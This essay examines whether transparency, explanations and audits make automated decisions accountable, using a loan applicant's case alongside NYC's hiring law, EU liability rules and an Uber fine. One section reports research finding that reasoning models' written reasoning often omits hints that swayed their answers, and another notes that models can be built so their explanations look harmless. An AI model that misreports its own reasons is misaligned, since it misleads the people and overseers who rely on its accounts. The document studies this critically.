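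It also matters whether the bank explains the score or the decision. The earlier applicant, with €40,000 and no missed payments, still passes if we only lower the income, which leaves a score of 7, or only add the missed payment, which leaves 5. Only the two changes together cause a refusal. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, whichever change comes second gets the full −1, so each gets −½ on average over the two possible orders. The missed payment is three times as important as income for Ana's score, but they are equally important for the decision.

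LIME, another common method, generates many applicants who differ slightly from Ana and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results. If those results are the scores from the bank's formula, LIME recovers the weights 2 and −3. If they are the decisions, and all the generated applicants have one missed payment and earn less than €40,000, every result is a rejection and LIME would report that income has no effect.

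Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they answer different questions. Günther and colleagues review research showing that these disagreements are common and often large, and that the results depend on the developer's settings. Developers can even build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless, which is hard for auditors to detect afterwards.

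### What publishing a network's weights adds

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its formula with a large neural network, publishes every weight and logs every run. An auditor can rerun her application and get the same score. The system is about as transparent as a bank could make it, but nobody can tell from the weights why Ana got that score, and interpretability researchers can work out only parts of what such a network does.

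Górski argues that even the source code, weights, attribution scores and training data together would not give an applicant anything to act on. This argument is convincing for the network but too strong for Ana's original formula, which the bank could explain in a short letter.

The auditor could still find counterfactuals by running the network on altered applications, which is the best argument for treating explanation as an application of transparency here. But the auditor needs only to run the network for this, not to see the published weights. A sealed copy that accepted applications and returned scores would work equally well.

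Explanations found this way have a limit, which Günther and colleagues express mathematically. Before Ana receives an explanation, she knows the bank's decision on her application and perhaps something about the kind of model it uses. Many models fit what she knows, and an explanation may rule some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of other applicants. If it isn't, she can't reliably conclude anything from it about how the model treats other applications, including one she might make next year.

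Common explanations are provably uninformative when the model can be arbitrarily complicated. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions with no limit on how fast they change. The same explanations become informative for shallow trees and for functions that can't change faster than a fixed rate.

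The bank's formula is simple in this sense. If Ana knows that its score always rises with income and that €40,000 would have been enough, she also knows that €41,000 would have been. She couldn't assume this if the bank used a neural network whose behavior she didn't know. She could get a raise to €41,000, apply again with the same payment record and still be rejected, even though the bank had correctly told her that €40,000 would have been enough.

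Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. For example, a guarantee that a higher income never lowers the score would solve Ana's problem. Such a guarantee describes the whole system, so it partly supports Boche and colleagues, because a useful explanation of one decision may depend on knowing something about all of the system's decisions. But the bank could have an independent expert verify the guarantee without publishing any of the model's weights.

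These theorems give reason to doubt Doshi-Velez and colleagues' optimism, which assumes that training already produces fairly simple boundaries between outcomes because developers don't want tiny changes in the input to cause chaotic changes in the result. That may be true of a particular bank's network, but somebody has to check. Post-hoc explanations usually appeal to companies because they can keep a complicated model and explain it afterwards, but the theorems suggest that these explanations are most dependable when the model was simple to begin with.

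### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The CJEU treats explanations mainly as a means of contesting decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested whether the common explanation methods can serve that purpose, using the bank's own aims as the standard. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who will. A decision is therefore correct on the evidence if it follows from the applicant's true details, the real chance that someone with those details will repay, and the risk the bank has chosen to accept.

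They then considered what people can infer when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Suppose the bank's network refuses Ana, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her with €35,100. It seems absurd for €100 to make the difference, and she may be right that two such similar applicants deserve the same answer. But the mistake could be the approval at €35,100 rather than her refusal.

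LIME has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, which suggests that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. Her own refusal could still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one near her case is weak evidence that her refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues also reached this conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision.

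They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. If 60 of 100 such models refuse Ana and 40 approve her, at least 40 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct.
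- **Incorrect details.** Ana proves that the missed payment isn't hers, and the model approves her when the bank corrects the record.
- **Relevant facts the model didn't consider.** Ana might have paid her rent on time for ten years. The bank probably has no model for weighing this, so she would have to persuade a person.

To use the evidence about incorrect details, Ana needs a list of the values the bank recorded and a way to run a corrected application, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. The calculation is the same as for a counterfactual, but Ana chooses which change to test. In an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the bank's search program chooses, and the closest change may not involve the faulty item. This helps explain why *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* considers counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data.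 The paper proposes changing how organisations use them, not abandoning them.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. They acknowledge the cost of training extra models and reviewing extra documents, and the risk that what-if access will expose commercial secrets. That risk is real for a formula as simple as the one in Ana's case, but the bank could reduce it by returning only the decision and limiting the number of queries.

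### A language model's account of its own reasons

A bank that used a language model to assess applications could ask the same model to write the refusal letters. The letters would be fluent, but the reasons in them might be false. One language model, for example, described carrying the one after it had added numbers another way.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note attributing an answer to a professor. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones. A bank would still be unwise to assume that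 a model's written reasoning includes everything that influenced its decision.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people, too, are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, and recommend that for now the law hold AI systems to a standard similar to the one for people. The comparison is fair, but a bank can test software in a way that it can't test a loan officer. If the model's letter gives the missed payment as the decisive reason, the bank can remove the missed payment and run the application again, several times if the results vary. If the model still refuses the loan, the stated reason was wrong. If it approves the loan, the missed payment mattered, though something the letter left out may have mattered as well.

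### Do explanations help the people who read them?

A true explanation can still be unclear to its reader. Górski describes research in which lawyers were shown passages of text, marked to show which fragments had most influenced an AI system's classification. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and they were unsure how to interpret the markings.

Readers may also trust explanations too much when they are easy to read. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes controlled studies by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues. People who received a fluent explanation caught the AI system's mistakes 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for people who received only a number for the system's confidence in its answer. The first version of the researchers' paper presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". Their August 2026 revision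 reported that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that explanations make people worse at finding errors.

According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, research at University College Dublin found that explaining how the AI worked made people trust AI-assisted court rulings more and made them less likely to say they would appeal an unfavourable one. Fewer appeals are welcome when rulings are right, but the explanation also discourages people from challenging wrong rulings, which it is supposed to help them do.

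### Explanation and justification

Górski argues that organisations should justify their decisions instead of describing their models. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, but doesn't have to describe the mental processes behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply formally while telling the customer nothing useful.

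*An Uninterpretable Right*, another work of legal scholarship, describes explanation rights as a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

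However, someone can write a good justification after the fact that has nothing to do with why the system refused the loan. If the bank's network had marked Ana down for her postcode, the bank could still send her a reasonable-looking letter citing her missed payment. Only a test of the network, such as changing the postcode and running it again, would show that the postcode had counted against her.

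In Ana's actual case, she received an accurate explanation but no justification. She needs to know which facts the program used, and she also needs the bank to justify relying on them. The developer can build software that reports those facts, but the bank has to provide the justification, and it may not do so unless someone can compel it to.

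## Does transparency make anyone accountable?

Transparency alone doesn't make anyone accountable. It gives people information, but someone must also be able to question the organisation, judge what it did and impose consequences. Courts and regulators can sometimes do this without seeing how a system works, though they usually need records of what the organisation did with it.

### What transparency contributes

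In Bovens's account of this relationship, the organisation is the actor, and whoever questions and judges it is the forum. Suppose Ana's bank publishes its whole formula while somebody else's missed payment is still on her file. The formula contributes to some parts of this relationship and not to others:

| What accountability requires | What the published formula contributes |
|---|---|
| An actor with a duty to answer | Nothing. Ana still doesn't know who must deal with her complaint |
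| Information about the actor's conduct | The rule, but not how anyone checked that the missed payment was hers |
| A justification | Nothing directly. People can see that a missed payment costs 3 points, but not why |
| A forum that can ask questions | Better questions, but no duty to answer them |
| A judgement | Evidence, if the forum has a standard to judge by |
| Possible consequences | Nothing, apart from bad publicity |

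The standard is easy to overlook. Kacianka and Pretschner report that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who surveyed definitions of accountability, thinks it requires "standard or measurable expectations". If nobody has decided how carefully a bank must check the records it buys, a court can see that refusing Ana was a mistake but will find it harder to decide whether the bank did anything wrong.

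A system may also involve several actors. Maranke Wieringa, whose 2020 survey applies Bovens's definition to algorithms, expects developers, decision-makers and users each to account for their own part in a system. The bank's formula is mostly evidence about the developer's part, but Ana's complaint is about the credit-reporting agency and the bank.

### When everyone can see the mistake

In 2011 a programmer introduced a mistake into OpenSSL, free software that encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was longer, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords. Hundreds of thousands of servers used the code and anyone could read it, but nobody reported the flaw, now known as Heartbleed, until 2014.

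The researcher danah boyd used this example at a European Parliament event in 2016, in remarks published as Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*. She noted that the conditions for finding the flaw were unusually good. Skilled programmers worked with the code regularly, everyone agreed on what it should do, and many businesses had a financial interest in its security. For a system that makes decisions about people, there may not even be agreement on what a fair result is.

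After the discovery, anyone could check the repair because the code was open. The project's public history also showed who had written the faulty lines and who had approved them. But OpenSSL relied mainly on volunteers, and its licence disclaimed liability, so a website owner who lost money had no realistic claim against them.

Heartbleed is weaker evidence about loan decisions than about security. A security flaw can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it or exploits it, but Ana knows that the bank refused her, so she has a reason to read the formula. Even so, a motivated reader may need more than code. boyd's example is Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts for each user partly by comparing that user's data with other people's. The program would reveal little without that data, and releasing the data would violate users' privacy.

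Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) lists ten limitations of transparency. Exposure may change nothing if an organisation is powerful enough to ignore it. An organisation can also hide an important document by releasing thousands of others with it. Disclosure can harm people whose information becomes public. A system may also change so often that any description of it is soon out of date.

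Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of only inside it, by studying how its software, data, staff and institutions work together. This would help Ana because the mistake in her case happened before the formula ran. But she would need the agency's matching records as well as the bank's rule, so their proposal requires disclosing more kinds of information. Their argument is a much stronger objection to the idea that publishing code is enough than to transparency in general.

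### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to select candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The law also requires employers to publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

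Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or carry great weight in the decision, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* is named for this uncertainty. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results kept them private.

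The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller audited its work between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

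The law was hard to enforce partly because it relied on employers' disclosures to expose bad practice. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the agency had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Candidates often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so the agency couldn't rely on their complaints instead.

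Even a published audit may do little for a job seeker. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the 2024 study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. The law also doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that gets a poor ratio, though they could still face a discrimination claim. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

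The law did lead some employers to give up the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The possible penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, so bad publicity or a discrimination lawsuit may have worried them more.

Most organisations in New York disclosed nothing, so the city is a poor test of what happens when they do. It is better evidence that a duty to disclose needs a forum that actively enforces it. The agency has since promised to enforce the law more actively, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

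### Who should see the rule?

Disclosure can also weaken the system it describes. *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (Talbert, 2026) separates "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, data and results, from "operational transparency", which shows its criteria to the people it evaluates. People who know the criteria can satisfy them without achieving what the criteria are supposed to measure. Talbert considers this a serious risk when three conditions hold: people have strong incentives to improve their results, they can work out how the inputs affect the decision, and what the algorithm measures differs from what it is for.

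Ana's formula meets the first two conditions but probably not the third. An applicant who earns more or pays bills on time is more likely to repay, so people trying to raise their scores would do the bank little harm. But if a formula gave 2 points for owning three credit cards, applicants could open two more in an afternoon and raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

Talbert's main examples are credit scoring and search engines, which whole industries have learned to game. But those industries grew while the exact formulas were secret. Secrecy may have made gaming slower and more expensive, but it also favoured people who could pay for advice.

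He accepts that less disclosure makes decisions harder to challenge. People should still know that an organisation used an algorithm, what general kinds of information it considered and how to seek a remedy. He answers the objection that regulators may fail to act by arguing that governments should strengthen them with independent auditors and compulsory reports on unequal results. That is a reasonable long-term answer, but New York's record suggests that applicants could wait a long time for it. In the meantime, public disclosure at least lets journalists and researchers investigate.

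### Checking a rule without seeing it

A regulator may be able to confirm that an organisation followed a rule without seeing the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how, and argues that organisations should be able to prove "procedural regularity", which means that they fixed a rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone.

Their method uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. It fixes the contents without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's bank could use them like this:

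1. Before it considers any applications, the bank combines its weights and threshold with a long random number and calculates a short code from them. It publishes this code as its commitment. In practice nobody can work back from the code to the rule, and the bank can't find a different rule that produces the same code. Without the random number, a rival could try likely weights until the code matched.
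2. When Ana applies, the bank sends her its decision and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the committed rule, applied to the income and missed payment on her file, leads to a refusal.
3. Ana, or a consumer group acting for her, runs a program that checks the proof against the published commitment.
4. If she disputes the rule itself, a court can order the bank to open the commitment by handing over the rule and the random number. The court recalculates the code, so the bank can't get away with producing a more presentable rule.

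It may seem impossible to prove something about secret numbers, but Ana's formula is simple enough to show how it can work. Some commitments let anyone add up the hidden numbers without opening them. Count income in steps of €5,000, so that the weight on income is 1 and Ana's income is 7. If a is the weight on income, b is the penalty for a missed payment and t is the threshold, her shortfall is

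t − (7a − b) = 5 − (7 − 3) = 1

The bank publishes separate commitments to a, b and t. Anyone who knows Ana's details can combine these commitments into a commitment to her shortfall without learning any of the numbers. The bank then only has to prove that the hidden shortfall is at least 1. To do this, it subtracts 1, writes the result as a binary number with a fixed number of digits, which is possible only if the result isn't negative, and commits to each digit.

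The bank still has to show that each hidden digit is a 0 or a 1 without revealing which, and it does this by answering a random challenge. If the digit is neither, the bank can answer correctly only by guessing the challenge beforehand, which is practically impossible because there are so many possibilities. Random numbers mixed into the answer hide the digit.

Kroll and colleagues also consider lotteries, such as the US diversity visa lottery. Publishing the source code wouldn't show that officials had run the lottery honestly, since they could run it repeatedly until a friend won. Officials can rule this out by committing to a secret random number before the draw and combining it with one they can't control or predict.

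A zero-knowledge proof fills a gap in Boche and colleagues' approach by showing an outsider that a particular decision followed the committed rule. Their theorems show only whether a faithful implementation can exist. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program, which matters little for a model with two weights but much more for a large neural network.

A valid proof doesn't show that the decision was right. If the developer typed 3 instead of 1, the bank can prove that it charged everyone 3 points. It can also prove that it applied its formula correctly even if the missed payment it counted was somebody else's. Kroll and colleagues leave it to courts, legislators and other overseers to judge the rule.

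### Liability for results

Joshua New and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, want regulators to focus on harm instead of disclosure. *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (2018) proposes holding operators (deployers, in the terms used here) mainly responsible. An operator should have controls to check that the algorithm works as intended and to find and correct harmful results. Regulators would consider the harm and the quality of those controls before deciding on a penalty.

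The Niskanen Center, another think tank, summarises their reasons: operators decide how to use a system, many existing laws against discrimination already apply to algorithmic decisions, and a machine learning model may be impossible to understand even with all its code and data. New and Castro also fear that transparency rules would expose companies' source code to competitors.

Their proposal would give Ana an obvious party to complain to. It works less well when the deployer can't find the fault, for example because it bought a finished score from a company that keeps its method secret. Their objection to transparency also assumes that it means publishing code and data, but the law on explanations requires much less.

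The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, puts liability mainly on the manufacturer, which can be a software developer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Somebody harmed by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but the directive makes this easier:

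- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to prove otherwise.

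Under the directive's introductory text, a claimant also doesn't have to explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Suppose a partly self-driving car hits a cyclist in clear weather and nobody can work out why its neural network failed to respond. The cyclist could still win by showing that a defect probably caused the crash. A court could therefore hold the manufacturer liable without the clear understanding of the algorithm that Boche and colleagues consider necessary for accountability.

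Ana can't use the directive because it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Ana would have to rely on data protection law, consumer credit law or her country's ordinary rules on negligence and contracts.

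### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions and hadn't told drivers enough about them. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

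Uber's software might flag a driver for suspected fraud if the driver took an unnecessary detour or accepted a trip without apparently intending to complete it, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case depended on what the French data protection authority (CNIL), in *Automated decisions* (2026), calls the "complete absence of human intervention", not on whether the software's flags were correct. Investigators therefore had to establish what Uber's staff did, which is a different task from working out how its fraud detection reached a result.

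The evidence began with drivers, who requested the data Uber held about them with help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital-rights group. The group's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), describes research showing that deactivation was automated and that drivers got no warning or chance to appeal. In 2020 a French human rights organisation took the complaints of more than 170 drivers to the CNIL, which later worked with the Dutch authority to carry out checks and analyse the evidence.

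It is harder to say which evidence persuaded the authority. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* notes that the authority announced the fine without publishing the full decision, so its detailed assessment of the evidence wasn't public.

Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said it had ended these policies years ago. A reliable record of who reviewed each of the 126 cases, when, and what they looked at would do much to settle the disagreement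 about permanent deactivations.

The case supports parts of both arguments about transparency. The authority could penalise Uber without making Uber's algorithm public, but the drivers needed their data to start the process, and Uber had made it hard to get. In 2023 the same authority fined Uber €10 million, partly because Uber had put the request form in an awkward place in its app and sent drivers answers that were hard to understand, according to the Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

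Uber has appealed, so the fine may not stand. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis finding that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to May 2026. An administrative fine also does not compensate anyone who lost income. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek that compensation, more than six years after the first complaint.

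EU law on this kind of work has become stricter since 2022. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

### Records and blame

Ana's bank can prove that it followed its secret rule only if it published a commitment beforehand. Similarly, a court can't order a developer to disclose a log that never existed. The developer may also need good records itself to overturn a presumption that its product was defective.

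Engineers can work out in advance which records an investigator would need. Kacianka and Pretschner propose drawing a causal model, a diagram of which events influence which others, and checking it against the organisation's chosen definition of accountability. In Ana's case, the diagram would link the agency's matching of the record to her score, and the score to the refusal. It would show which steps need a record and what the bank can safely leave out, such as details that did not influence the decision.

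Explanations are a less reliable basis for deciding who was at fault. Lima and colleagues warn that when software explains its decisions, people may treat the software as the decision-maker and blame it, and pay less attention to the company that built it. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. That research did not test whether explanations increase the blame, so this part of their argument is still a prediction.

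Lima and colleagues also expect explanations to shift blame onto the people affected by the decisions. A counterfactual explanation can make it seem that a person had control over the result, even when they could do nothing about it. Developers could use this impression to avoid responsibility, which is one reason the researchers prefer readable models and binding regulation to explanations added afterwards.

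"You would have passed without the missed payment" is true of Ana's score, but most readers would assume that she had failed to pay a bill. The bank could make the sentence harder to misread by adding which agency supplied the record, who at the bank was responsible for checking it, and how she could dispute it.
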